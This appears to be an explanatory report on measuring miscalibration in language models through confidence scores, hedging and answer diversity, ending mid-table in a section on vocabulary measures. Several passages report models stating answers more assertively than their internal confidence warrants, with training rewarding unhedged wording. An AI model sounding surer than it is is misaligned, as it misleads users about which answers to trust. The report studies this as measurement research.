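# Hedging, Vocabulary and Answer Diversity as Signs of Miscalibration in Language Models

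## What calibration is, and why hedging and variety might reveal its loss

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word). Calibration is how closely the confidence stated or implied in a model's answers matches how often those answers are right. A model is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy on average. Overconfidence matters because people decide what to check and what to act on partly by how sure an answer sounds.

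Measuring calibration requires questions with known answers and a numerical measure of the model's confidence. Ordinary chatbot use provides neither, but it produces plenty of text. From that text, anyone can count how many answers contain a hedge (a word or phrase such as "perhaps" or "I think" that weakens the commitment to a claim), count how many different words appear, and measure how much ten answers to the same question differ. If a model hedges less than its predecessor or gives the same answer every time, it may have become overconfident, but it may equally have become better at the questions, or its developers may have changed only its style.

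### Scoring confidence against answers

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate the idea with 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8. If the model is calibrated, about 80 of them are right. In general, for every confidence level $p$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

No finite test can check this at every value of $p$. Researchers therefore sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

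$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $n$ is the number of answers and $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 40 are right, and 50 with confidence 0.6, of which 30 are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.1 and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.05. The absolute value throws away the direction of the gap. Had all 50 of the first group been right, the ECE would again have been 0.05, this time from underconfidence. To find overconfidence one has to subtract accuracy from mean confidence and keep the sign: here 0.75 minus 0.70.

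The number of bins also affects the score. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to read confidence from the internal states of Qwen2.5 models, a family of small open models. On the same 842 questions, this signal had an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10, so two papers could report different scores for the same behaviour.

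A worse problem is that confidence scores can have a low ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that is right exactly half the time and compare ways of assigning confidence to its answers. An oracle that assigns 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one has an ECE of 0. A rule that assigns 0.5 to every answer also has an ECE of 0. A third rule, which assigns 0.75 to right answers and 0.25 to wrong ones, has an ECE of 0.25, which is worse than the ECE of numbers drawn at random between 0.25 and 0.75. Yet a user who trusted only answers scored above 0.5 under this third rule would accept every right answer and reject every wrong one.

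The constant 0.5 lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence signal to rank right answers above wrong ones. Discrimination is usually scored by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the signal ranks a randomly drawn wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly drawn right one. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) defines it equivalently as the chance that the right answer gets the higher confidence. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies that ties earn half credit. This matters for hedges because an answer either has one or does not, so many pairs tie. In the example of Subramani and colleagues, the oracle and the 0.75/0.25 rule both have an AUROC of 1, and the constant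 has 0.5.

### A shift in level and a loss of discrimination

If the earlier model, with 50 answers at 0.9 and 50 at 0.6, now gets 45 of the first group and 30 of the second right, it is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.70. Suppose further training then raises every 0.9 to 0.99 and every 0.6 to 0.85 without changing the answers. Mean confidence rises to 0.92 while accuracy stays at 0.75, so the model is badly overconfident, but its AUROC is still 0.70. Anyone who knows how the numbers shifted can convert them back to the original confidences without losing information.

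Suppose instead that training keeps the two confidence levels but scrambles which answers get them, so that three quarters of the answers at each level are right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the model is not overconfident on average. But its confidence no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC is 0.5), and rescaling cannot restore that information.

Statisticians in other fields routinely distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is the ability to rank cases correctly. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) gives the example of a medical model that ranks patients correctly by risk but consistently overestimates their chance of disease. It also cites a review in which discrimination was reported for 63% of models and calibration for only 36%.

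A recent experiment shows that a model's calibration can worsen while its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones almost as well as before. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, another small open model, on its own answers for five rounds and tested each version on the same 600 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy went from 57.3% to 56.7% and AUROC from 0.711 to 0.704, both close to no change. Measured from a calibrated starting point, however, mean confidence ended about 5 percentage points above accuracy. (The "temperature" in the title is the overall level of confidence, not the setting that controls randomness in generation.) The ranking did get worse at the very top, where accuracy on the fifth of the questions with the highest confidence fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. Raw ECE rose by only 0.015 because the original model's mean confidence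 was already 96.3% and had almost no room to rise.

Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite combination, good calibration with poor discrimination. They used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which splits into parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over bins, so lower is better. Resolution is how widely the bins' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right. On the 842 questions, where 28% of the answers were right, the models' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037 and a resolution of 0.032. Agreement among ten sampled answers had a worse ECE, 0.070, but a better resolution, 0.064, and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171.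 Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the base rate of 28%.

So asking whether a model has lost calibration involves at least two questions, and counting hedges or distinct answers might help answer one but not the other.

### The argument from hedging

A hedge amounts to a crude confidence score with two values. A well-calibrated speaker hedges where it is likely to be wrong. If a speaker starts hedging less but makes errors just as often, it must state more of those errors as plain assertions, so it has become more overconfident.

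The words "at equal accuracy" carry most of the weight. Take three invented models that each answer the same 1,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Hedged answers | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| Hedged answers that are wrong | 200 | 80 | 48 |
| Hedging rate | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| Unhedged error share | 33% | 20% | 84% |
| Share of right answers with a hedge | 14% | 4% | 10% |
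| AUROC of the hedge | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

The unhedged error share is the share of wrong answers that have no hedge. It is 100 of 300 for A, 20 of 100 for B, and 252 of 300 for C. For a signal with only two values, AUROC reduces to $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + h_w - h_r)$, where $h_w$ is the share of wrong answers with a hedge and $h_r$ is the share of right answers with a hedge.

Suppose A is last year's model. If B is this year's, the hedging rate has fallen by more than half but nothing has gone wrong, because B makes a third as many errors as A and hedges four fifths of them. If C is this year's, the same fall is the deterioration that the argument predicts. Counting hedges alone cannot distinguish these cases, since B and C both hedge 12% of their answers.

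A is right a third of the time when it hedges and 86% of the time when it does not. A reader who takes these rates as the confidence that hedged and unhedged answers express will attribute an average confidence of 79% to B and C, which hedge as often as A. B is right 90% of the time, so by this measure it is underconfident by about 11 points. C is right 70% of the time, so it is overconfident by about 9 points.

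If we know how many errors a model made, we can still use its hedge count to work out the minimum number left unhedged. A model with 300 errors and 120 hedges leaves at least 180 errors (60%) unhedged, wherever the hedges fall. C leaves more than this minimum because 72 of its hedges are on right answers. In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review tested whether chatbots could identify news articles from a snippet. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time in that test and hedged in 7.5% of its responses. Even if all those hedges were on wrong answers, about 89% of the wrong answers had none. For a model like B, with more hedges than errors, the minimum is zero, so the counts can't show whether any errors went unhedged.

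The unhedged error share also fails to detect indiscriminate hedging. A model that opens every answer with "I think" scores 0%, even though its hedges are no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.5). Evaluations should therefore also report the share of right answers that are hedged.

The reasoning above assumes that a hedge expresses doubt, but people often hedge for other reasons. Ulmer and colleagues review linguistic research in which speakers hedge to be polite, and hedge more when addressing someone of higher status or when the consequences are serious. Hedging words are also imprecise. People use and understand "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. Models learn from text by such speakers, so only tests against known answers can establish whether the models' hedges coincide with their errors at all.

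### How training can change the wording

A model's hedging habits come from several stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents rather than answering questions. Post-training then includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation, in which people or other models judge which of several answers is better and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a form of preference optimisation that first fits a reward model to predict the judgements, then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on judged pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

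None of these stages normally rewards calibrated wording. Ulmer and colleagues counted epistemic markers (expressions of certainty or doubt) in four datasets for supervised fine-tuning. Expressions of certainty outnumbered those of doubt in three of them, although ambiguous expressions were the largest group in most. The researchers also cite a 2024 finding that reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with either kind of marker, and gave hedged statements negative scores. Such training can lead a model to drop its hedges without any change in its knowledge.

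If a model hedges less but is no more accurate, the change is more than stylistic, because readers meet more errors stated as plain fact, whatever happens inside the model. Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds to a reader. Internal confidence is an estimate from the model's token probabilities or from the agreement among its repeated answers. The match between the two is called faithful calibration, and a model can have it while being wrong about everything. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had models of the GPT-4 generation assess political statements and found that their explanations were highly assertive even when internal confidence was low. Ghosh and colleagues more recently found a similar mismatch in the much smaller Qwen2.5 models, where stated confidence before any correction had a rank correlation of only 0.086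 with the internal and sampling-based signals. A fall in hedging is therefore evidence about expressed certainty. Internal confidence needs a different measure, and the variety of a model's answers is an obvious candidate.

### The argument from variety

Ask a model the same question ten times and the answers may differ, because software normally picks each token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. If six answers out of ten agree, one can read this as a confidence of 0.6. Del and colleagues write the agreement among $K$ sampled answers as

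$$\text{SC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a],$$

where $\hat a$ is the most common answer and the bracket counts 1 for each answer that matches it. Now suppose that a model agrees with itself 6 times in 10 on every question of a test, and that its most common answer is right on 60% of the questions. Read as confidence, its agreement is calibrated. A later version agrees with itself 10 times in 10 and is still right on 60%. Its implied confidence is 1.0, and it is overconfident by 40 points. In this example the change is purely one of level, since the agreement was the same on every question to begin with and never ranked anything. In a model whose agreement used to be lower on the questions it got wrong, the same collapse would destroy discrimination too.

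As with hedges, accuracy decides the matter. Had the later version been right every time, its perfect agreement would have been perfectly calibrated.

How much a model's sampled answers vary also depends on the sampling temperature $T$, a setting separate from what the model has learned. Temperature rescales the model's raw scores $z_i$ before they become probabilities, $p_i \propto \exp(z_i/T)$. At $T=1$ the probabilities are the model's own, and as $T$ approaches 0 the model always picks the most likely token. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it will produce the first about 6 times in 10 at $T=1$, about 7 times in 10 at $T=0.5$, and every time near $T=0$, without any further training. Temperature can vary even within one study. Del and colleagues followed the recommendations of each model's developers and sampled one of their three models at 1.0 and the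 other two at 0.6. They also preferred AUROC to ECE for judging agreement, because agreement is a coarse measure whose precision depends on the number of answers drawn.

The argument does not apply to prompts with many correct answers, such as a request to name a tree. A model that replies "oak" ten times out of ten is right every time, so its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that names ten different trees is also right every time, but its agreement is only 1 in 10, so the formula would assign it a confidence of 0.1 and make it look severely underconfident. The first model may still represent the range of human answers poorly, since people asked for a tree would name many kinds, but fixing that would not make any of its answers more likely to be right.

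*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) sampled 200 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and used their entropy, a measure of spread, to predict which questions the model would get right. Entropy had some predictive power. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems whose solutions can be tested for correctness, it predicted less well as the models grew, because the larger models solved more of the hard problems, often with many different correct programs. The paper concluded that entropy was not a robust sign of whether a model knows an answer. Later methods group the answers by meaning before measuring the spread (semantic entropy), which removes differences in wording but still separates answers with different meanings, such as oak and pine.

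### Variety within a text, among answers and among models

"Less varied" can refer to three kinds of variety, which researchers do not always distinguish. Lexical diversity is the variety of words in a text or a set of texts. Response diversity is how much one model's answers to the same prompt differ. Variety among models is how much different models' answers to the same prompt differ.

Lexical diversity, response diversity and variety across models can each change without the others. A model that returns the same paragraph ten times has no response diversity, even if the paragraph's vocabulary is varied. If ten models are asked to name a tree, and each always names the same one but no two name the same tree, no model has any response diversity, but the variety across models is as large as it can be. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*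 (2026) treats variability within a model and differences across models as separate quantities, with a separate statistical fit for each.

Only response diversity can be converted directly into a confidence that one can check, and only on questions with right answers. Lexical diversity can't be converted this way, because "Canberra" is the correct capital of Australia in plain or ornate prose, and a shrinking vocabulary implies no particular probability of being right. If a shrinking vocabulary accompanies overconfidence, something else, such as a stage of training, must cause both, and only an experiment could show that.

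Variety among models has drawn much of the attention, but it is even less directly related to any one model's calibration. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended prompts at a sampling temperature of 1.0. They converted the answers into numerical vectors that represent meaning and measured the similarity between them, with 1 meaning identical. Within a single model, average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ran from 0.71 to 0.82, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page word for word. Because the prompts have no single right answer, these similarity scores cannot reveal a calibration error.

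Even as a measure of sameness, the similarity scores need a better baseline than the one in the original paper. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for randomly paired answers, nearly all to different prompts, which naturally have little in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of those pairs passed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess sameness remains. We don't know how much of it is peculiar to language models, because neither team collected people's answers to the same prompts.

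## How hedging and vocabulary are measured

The hedging rates of models A, B and C were given. To measure hedging in real answers, researchers have to decide what counts as a hedge and then find the hedges in thousands of texts. They use word lists, graded lexicons, trained scorers and LLM judges, which can rate the same sentence differently.

We can compare the measures using the sentence "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021." It comes from the data that Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected for *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, in which online workers rated how confident hedged sentences sound on a scale from 0 to 100. Five workers rated this one 50, 55, 60, 45 and 65, a mean of 55.

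### Word lists and their errors

The simplest method is to make a list of words and phrases that express doubt and have a program search each answer for them. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, sort the main English forms into modal adjectives and adverbs ("probable", "probably"), attitude verbs ("believe", "doubt") and modal auxiliaries ("may", "might", "must"). A program using a list of these forms will count "might" in the sample sentence as one hedge, but it will miss "if I recall correctly" unless the researcher has added that phrase.

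Counting a second hedge would not necessarily help. The workers' instructions gave "It might have been on April 15 2011" as an example of a sentence that deserves a rating of 30. The sample sentence contains both "might have been" and "if I recall correctly", yet its mean rating was 55. Perhaps the second phrase suggests a real memory and so makes the date sound more reliable. A single comparison can't establish that, but it is a reason to doubt that each added hedge lowers the rating.

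Many words on a list of hedging words can also be used without expressing doubt about the answer, and a model can express doubt without using any of the listed words.

| Invented sentence | Word found | Why the count is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I think you should see a doctor." | think | The phrase makes advice more polite |
| "You may take the tablets with food." | may | The word gives permission |
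| "There is no doubt that it was 1586." | doubt | The negation turns doubt into certainty |
| "Critics warned that it might fail, but it works." | might | The doubt is the critics', and the writer rejects it |
| "It was either the first or the second episode." | none | The writer can't decide between two answers |

A researcher can fix some of these miscounts, for instance by skipping "doubt" after "no", but "may" is a hedge in "you may be right" and gives permission in "you may leave", and only the words after it differ. Researchers also have to decide how broad the list should be. Tao and colleagues reproduce a guide to hedging in academic prose that includes "often" and "many". "Students often use smartphones" is a weaker claim than "students always use smartphones", but a writer can be completely sure of the weaker claim.

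These errors can make differences between models look smaller than they are. Suppose a list catches 70% of the answers that contain a hedge and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A true hedging rate $h$ then appears as $0.1 + 0.6h$, so the fall from 30% to 12% between model A and models B and C would look like a fall from 28% to 17%. If the errors are equally common on right and wrong answers, they also bring the AUROC of the hedges closer to 0.5. Model A's 0.76 would appear as 0.66, making its hedges seem less informative than they are. A change of topic can distort the comparison more. If a new model gives more advice, phrases like "you may want to" will raise its measured hedging rate even though it expresses no more doubt.

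### Graded lexicons

Counting hedges from a list gives "probably" and "my random guess is" equal weight. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, instead give each phrase a distribution of perceived confidence, because readers differ in how confident a phrase sounds to them. They use the Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is the phrase's average perceived confidence. The sum $\alpha+\beta$, called the concentration, is large when readers' ratings are close together.

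The five ratings of the sample sentence show how the fit works. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they have a mean $m$ of 0.55 and a variance $v$ of 0.00625. The Beta distribution with that mean and variance has

$$\alpha+\beta = \frac{m(1-m)}{v} - 1 = \frac{0.2475}{0.00625} - 1 = 38.6,$$

which gives $\alpha \approx 21.2$ and $\beta \approx 17.4$. Had the ratings had the same mean but a standard deviation of 20 points, the concentration would have been only about 5. A lexicon that stored the average alone would treat the two cases as identical.

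To build their lexicon, Yeh and colleagues asked chatbots for phrases ranging from "I have no idea" to "without a doubt". Another model worked each phrase into 20 sentences based on statements that nobody can check, such as "The neighbour is home", so that knowledge of the facts would not influence the scores. Three small open models then scored each sentence three times, giving up to 180 scores per phrase. The spread of a curve therefore comes from disagreement among the models and among repeated runs of each, and may differ from the spread among human readers.

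Looking up the sample sentence in the lexicon would give one curve for "might" and perhaps another for "if I recall correctly", with no rule for combining them. Yeh and colleagues avoid this problem by having the three models score whole answers. They use the lexicon to find phrases that express a chosen level of confidence. They first estimate confidence in an answer from its wording, from token probabilities or from agreement among 20 sampled answers. They then correct the estimate with a curve fitted on 30% of the questions, which they set aside for fitting, pick the five phrases whose distributions are closest to the corrected estimate, and have a model rewrite the answer with those phrases as a guide.

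They tested this on five open models and three sets of questions. When they estimated confidence from agreement among sampled answers, rewriting reduced the ECE of the wording by 45% to 59%, depending on the question set. The rewriting model was told to preserve the meaning and adjust only the tone, so this shows directly that hedging can change a great deal while a model's knowledge stays the same. It is less certain whether human readers would find the rewritten answers better calibrated, because the same three models scored both the phrases and the results.

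The distributions also allow a score for single answers, which Yeh and colleagues call Faithfulness Divergence. It treats the curve as the reader's belief before learning whether the answer is right. Learning that it is right adds 1 to $\alpha$, and learning that it is wrong adds 1 to $\beta$. The score is

$$\text{FD} = (\alpha+\beta)\cdot \text{KL}(\text{updated curve}\,\|\,\text{original curve}),$$

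where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the curve has moved. For the sample sentence, the score is about 0.4 if the date is right and 0.6 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with the same concentration but a mean of 0.9 would score about 4.3. Despite the name, this compares wording with the truth, whereas faithful calibration compares it with internal confidence.

### Trained scorers and LLM judges

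A trained scorer takes a whole text and returns a number, without looking up particular phrases. To build the scorer used for their results on political statements, Ghafouri and colleagues had 14 people rate 800 texts from 0 (hesitant or non-committal) to 10 (no room for doubt). The texts came in equal numbers from newspaper comments, Reddit arguments, scientific writing, a collection of persuasive arguments, and explanations by a Llama 3 model. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict the ratings. For the sample sentence, a scorer that matched the readers would return 5.5.

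Such a scorer can in principle learn that "either the first or the second" expresses doubt, but nobody can see which words produced a score. Ghafouri and colleagues print two examples with puzzling scores. One explanation confirms that Donald Trump "did indeed suggest" negotiating down the national debt and ends by insisting on the point, but its assertiveness, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.0. Much of that text reports economists' scepticism, so the scorer may have mistaken their doubt for the text's own, as a word list would. Another explanation, which dwells on how hard it is to establish an exact figure, scores 0.68.

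The scorer may also work less well on new kinds of text. Ghafouri and colleagues left out each of the five sources in turn, training the scorer on the other four and testing it on the one left out. Its standardised error was 1.42 on the Llama explanations, which are the closest to what a study of chatbots would score, and between 0.94 and 1.05 on the other sources. A fine-tuned Llama model with 11 billion parameters, which they added later, had an error of 0.92 on the Llama explanations.

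An LLM can judge hedging from instructions alone, without being trained for the task. Tao and colleagues reproduce a prompt, used by Yona, Aharoni and Geva in 2024, that tells the judge to extract each assertion from an answer and score from 0 to 1 how likely it is to be true, based only on the wording. In the prompt's examples, an answer with "I think" gets 0.8, and one that combines "I'm not really sure about this", "I think" and "may" gets 0.6. The examples also split "either the first or second episode" into two assertions scored 0.5 each, which shows the judge how to score a kind of doubt that a word list misses. A judge following these examples would probably score the sample sentence between 0.6 and 0.8, higher than the readers did. Researchers can also ask a judge which of two texts sounds more certain, which works better for comparing successive versions of one text.

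Instructions to judges and raters differ most on refusals. Yona and colleagues told their judge to give refusals the maximum score of 1.0, while Tao and colleagues told their workers to give explicit refusals 0. Yeh and colleagues directed their judge towards 100 for a firm statement that the information is insufficient and towards 0 for other abstentions. A new model that refuses more often could therefore seem more confident under one set of instructions and less confident under another.

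Sentences without any hedge raise a similar problem. Yeh and colleagues instruct their judges to score these towards 100, but Tao and colleagues' workers gave the plain statement "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina" a mean score of 78, against 90 for a sentence that began "I'm positive that". A model whose plain statements are right 80% of the time would therefore count as overconfident by 20 points if those statements are scored at 100, but as almost perfectly calibrated if they are scored at 78.

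### How well readers and tools agree

Automatic measures are only as good as the human judgements they are based on, and people agree only moderately about how sure a text sounds. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, the correlation between each coder's scores and the average score ranged from 0.50 to 0.81, with a mean of 0.70. The average probably included the coder's own scores, in which case agreement with the other coders was even lower.

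Tao and colleagues' ratings suggest even wider disagreement. They collected 50,000 ratings of 10,000 sentences and identified workers who had followed the instruction to give refusals a 0. For each level of confidence, they discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from those workers' mean. This left 12,762 ratings, about 26%. If everyone had rated like these workers and the ratings had followed a bell curve, about 68% would have remained. Many workers may have been careless, or attentive readers may differ widely on what a hedge conveys. The filter removes both kinds of rating. The final benchmark contains the 1,622 sentences with at least three remaining ratings, so its raters agree partly because Tao and colleagues selected for agreement.

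Against this benchmark, GPT-5 as a judge with a one-sentence instruction had a mean squared error of 183, or a typical error of about 14 points on the 100-point scale. With the longer prompt by Yona and colleagues, the error was 278, or about 17 points. A small model that Tao and colleagues trained on human ratings reached 51, or about 7 points, at almost no cost. The small model had an advantage because its training ratings came from the same pool of workers, under the same instructions, as the benchmark ratings. Refusals may also explain part of GPT-5's error with the longer prompt. Eleven benchmark sentences come from the level at which the speaker declines to answer, and if the judge gave all of them 100 where the workers gave 0, they would add 68 to the mean squared error.

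The scores from Yeh and colleagues' three-model panel agreed well with the human scores on the benchmark (rank correlation 0.85), but the panel's prompt included human ratings of hedging phrases from the same project, so this was not an independent test. One member of the panel, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, may also be a poor judge of hedging. Li and colleagues gave it and seven other models short stories in which, for example, a toy is in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the toy "has to" be in the third; if it rules out only one, the toy "may" be there. The Llama model chose the right expression 55.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and got both versions of a story right only 11.8% of the time, so it evidently tended to pick the same expression in both versions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 91.1% and 82.2%. Choosing a modal verb is a different task from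 rating one, and these models are from 2024, but a researcher who uses a small model as a judge should first check that it can distinguish "may" from "has to".

Ghafouri and colleagues compared their scorer's output with ratings from new readers. They took GPT-4's explanations of its verdicts on political statements, had GPT-4o write a more and a less assertive version of each, and collected 1,868 ratings from 467 Americans. The rank correlation between the scores and the ratings was 0.59 overall. It was 0.37 among the more assertive versions, 0.40 among the originals and 0.05 among the less assertive versions. Correlations usually shrink when texts are similar, but the last one was close to zero. The scores separated forceful texts from tentative ones but were almost no use for ranking the tentative ones, which are the texts a study of hedging most needs to rank.

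High percentages of agreement can also mislead when one category is rare. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, two annotators coded 77 refusals and agreed on 97.4% of them about whether the refusal was explicit. Their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was lower at 0.82:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 86% of the refusals, because nearly all fell into one category. For hedges, both of the LLM judges in the study matched the human labels on every example evaluated. That is encouraging, but if only a few of the refusals contained hedges, a judge that never found one would have scored almost as well.

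### Hedge counts when answers grow longer

Once they have found the hedges, researchers can report the share of answers that contain one, the share of sentences that contain one, or the number of hedges per 1,000 words. These measures can move in different directions as answers get longer. The table below compares two invented models whose answers grow from 5 sentences to 20, with 20 words in each sentence. One model has a 10% chance of hedging each sentence. The other hedges only its main claim, once per answer.

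| | Answers with a hedge | Sentences with a hedge | Hedges per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges 10% of sentences, 5 sentences | 41% | 10% | 5 |
| Hedges 10% of sentences, 20 sentences | 88% | 10% | 5 |
| Hedges main claim once, 5 sentences | 100% | 20% | 10 |
| Hedges main claim once, 20 sentences | 100% | 5% | 2.5 |

The share of answers containing a hedge more than doubles for the first model, although the model is no more likely to hedge than before. For the second model, hedges per 1,000 words and the share of hedged sentences both fall by three quarters, although it still hedges every main claim. Sentence length also affects the number of hedges per 1,000 words. If the first model's sentences grew from 20 words to 30, that number would fall from 5 to 3.3, while the share of hedged sentences stayed at 10%.

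None of the three denominators suits every case. For calibration, hedges should be counted over the unit that is right or wrong. If graders mark only the date in a four-paragraph answer, only a hedge on the date should count, not a "perhaps" about something else. The prompt by Yona and colleagues makes this possible by scoring each assertion separately, whereas a word list run over the full text can't separate hedges on the date from hedges on other claims.

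### Measures of vocabulary

Measures of vocabulary need no judgement about meaning, so there is no dispute about which words count. Their weakness is that each responds to something besides variety. The oldest is the type-token ratio (TTR), the number of different words (types) divided by the number of words in total (tokens). Take this text of 12 words:

"The river is long and the river is wide but it floods."

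"The", "river" and "is" each occur twice, so there are 9 types and the type-token ratio (TTR) is 9/12, or 0.75. Written out twice, the text has 24 words but still only 9 types, so the ratio falls to 0.375. That fall seems right, since the second half adds no new words. But the ratio also tends to fall as ordinary writing gets longer, because any writer has to reuse words like "the" and "is". A difference in TTR between a long answer and a short one therefore largely reflects their difference in length.

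The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) removes this effect by computing the ratio in a window of fixed size $w$, sliding the window along one word at a time and averaging the results:

$$\text{MATTR}_w = \frac{1}{N-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-w+1}\frac{V_i}{w},$$

where $N$ is the length of the text and $V_i$ the number of types in the $i$-th window. With a window of 12 words, the text scores 0.75. The doubled text has 13 windows, and each contains the same 12 words in a different rotation, so it also scores 0.75. MATTR doesn't react to length, but it can't detect repetition at a distance greater than its window. A model that repeats whole paragraphs could do so without lowering its score.

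The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) reflects how long a text runs, on average, before its words become repetitive. A program reads the text word by word, tracks the type-token ratio, and starts a new stretch each time the ratio drops below 0.72. MTLD is the length of the text divided by the number of stretches (an unfinished stretch at the end counts as a fraction), averaged over a forward and a backward reading. In the example, the ratio first drops below 0.72 at the seventh word, where it is 5/7. The remaining five words are all different, so they add nothing to the count, and the forward reading gives 12/1 = 12. For the doubled text, it gives 24/2 = 12.

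Distinct-$n$ extends the type-token ratio to sequences of $n$ words. The text has 11 pairs of neighbouring words, 9 of them different, so its distinct-2 is 0.82. Researchers often pool many answers before computing distinct-$n$, so it measures variety across answers as well as within them. The length problem then applies to the pool, since a larger pool contains more repeated phrases, and only pools of equal size can be compared fairly.

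Self-BLEU applies only to a set of texts. BLEU, a score from research on machine translation, measures how many of a text's word sequences, usually of one to four words, also occur in reference texts. For self-BLEU, each answer in turn is compared with all the others as references:

$$\text{self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{BLEU}\bigl(a_i, \{a_j : j \neq i\}\bigr),$$

where $K$ is the number of answers. A high score means little variety, and a set of identical answers scores 1. More answers mean more references to match, so here too the size of the set affects the score.

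The compression ratio is the size of a text file divided by its size after a program such as gzip has compressed it. Compression programs save space by replacing repeated strings with short references to an earlier copy, so repetitive text has a high ratio. The ratio can therefore detect copied paragraphs that MATTR misses, as long as the earlier copy is still within the program's memory. It also rises with repetition that has little to do with vocabulary, such as the symbols that format headings and bullet points.

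| Measure | Text once | Text twice | More variety gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTR | 0.75 | 0.375 | a higher score |
| MATTR, 12-word window | 0.75 | 0.75 | a higher score |
| MTLD | 12.7 | 12.1 | a higher score |
| Distinct-2 | 0.82 | 0.43 | a higher score |
| Self-BLEU | needs two texts | 1, if the copies count as two answers | a lower score |
| Compression ratio | low | higher | a lower score |

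All of these measures compare strings, so they count "physician" and "doctor" as different even when two answers mean the same thing. Comparing meanings requires embeddings or clusters of equivalent answers. The measures are also hard to use in calibration studies, because the questions with the clearest right answers tend to have the shortest answers. A reply of "Canberra" is too short for measuring vocabulary, and MATTR with a 50-word window can't be computed for a 20-word answer.

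### Language models and people on the same essay question

A comparison of human and machine essays shows how much the result depends on the measure. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025) asked 240 people and four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o4-mini and GPT-4.5) to write about whether broad knowledge is better than specialisation, an essay question from an English test. Each model wrote 30 essays at the default sampling temperature. The people were evenly split between native and non-native speakers and across four levels of education.

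| | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Words per essay | 466 | 273 |
| Different words per essay | 249 | 131 |
| MATTR, 50-word window | 42.99 | 38.49 |
| Dispersion (lower means more varied) | 6.87 | 16.39 |

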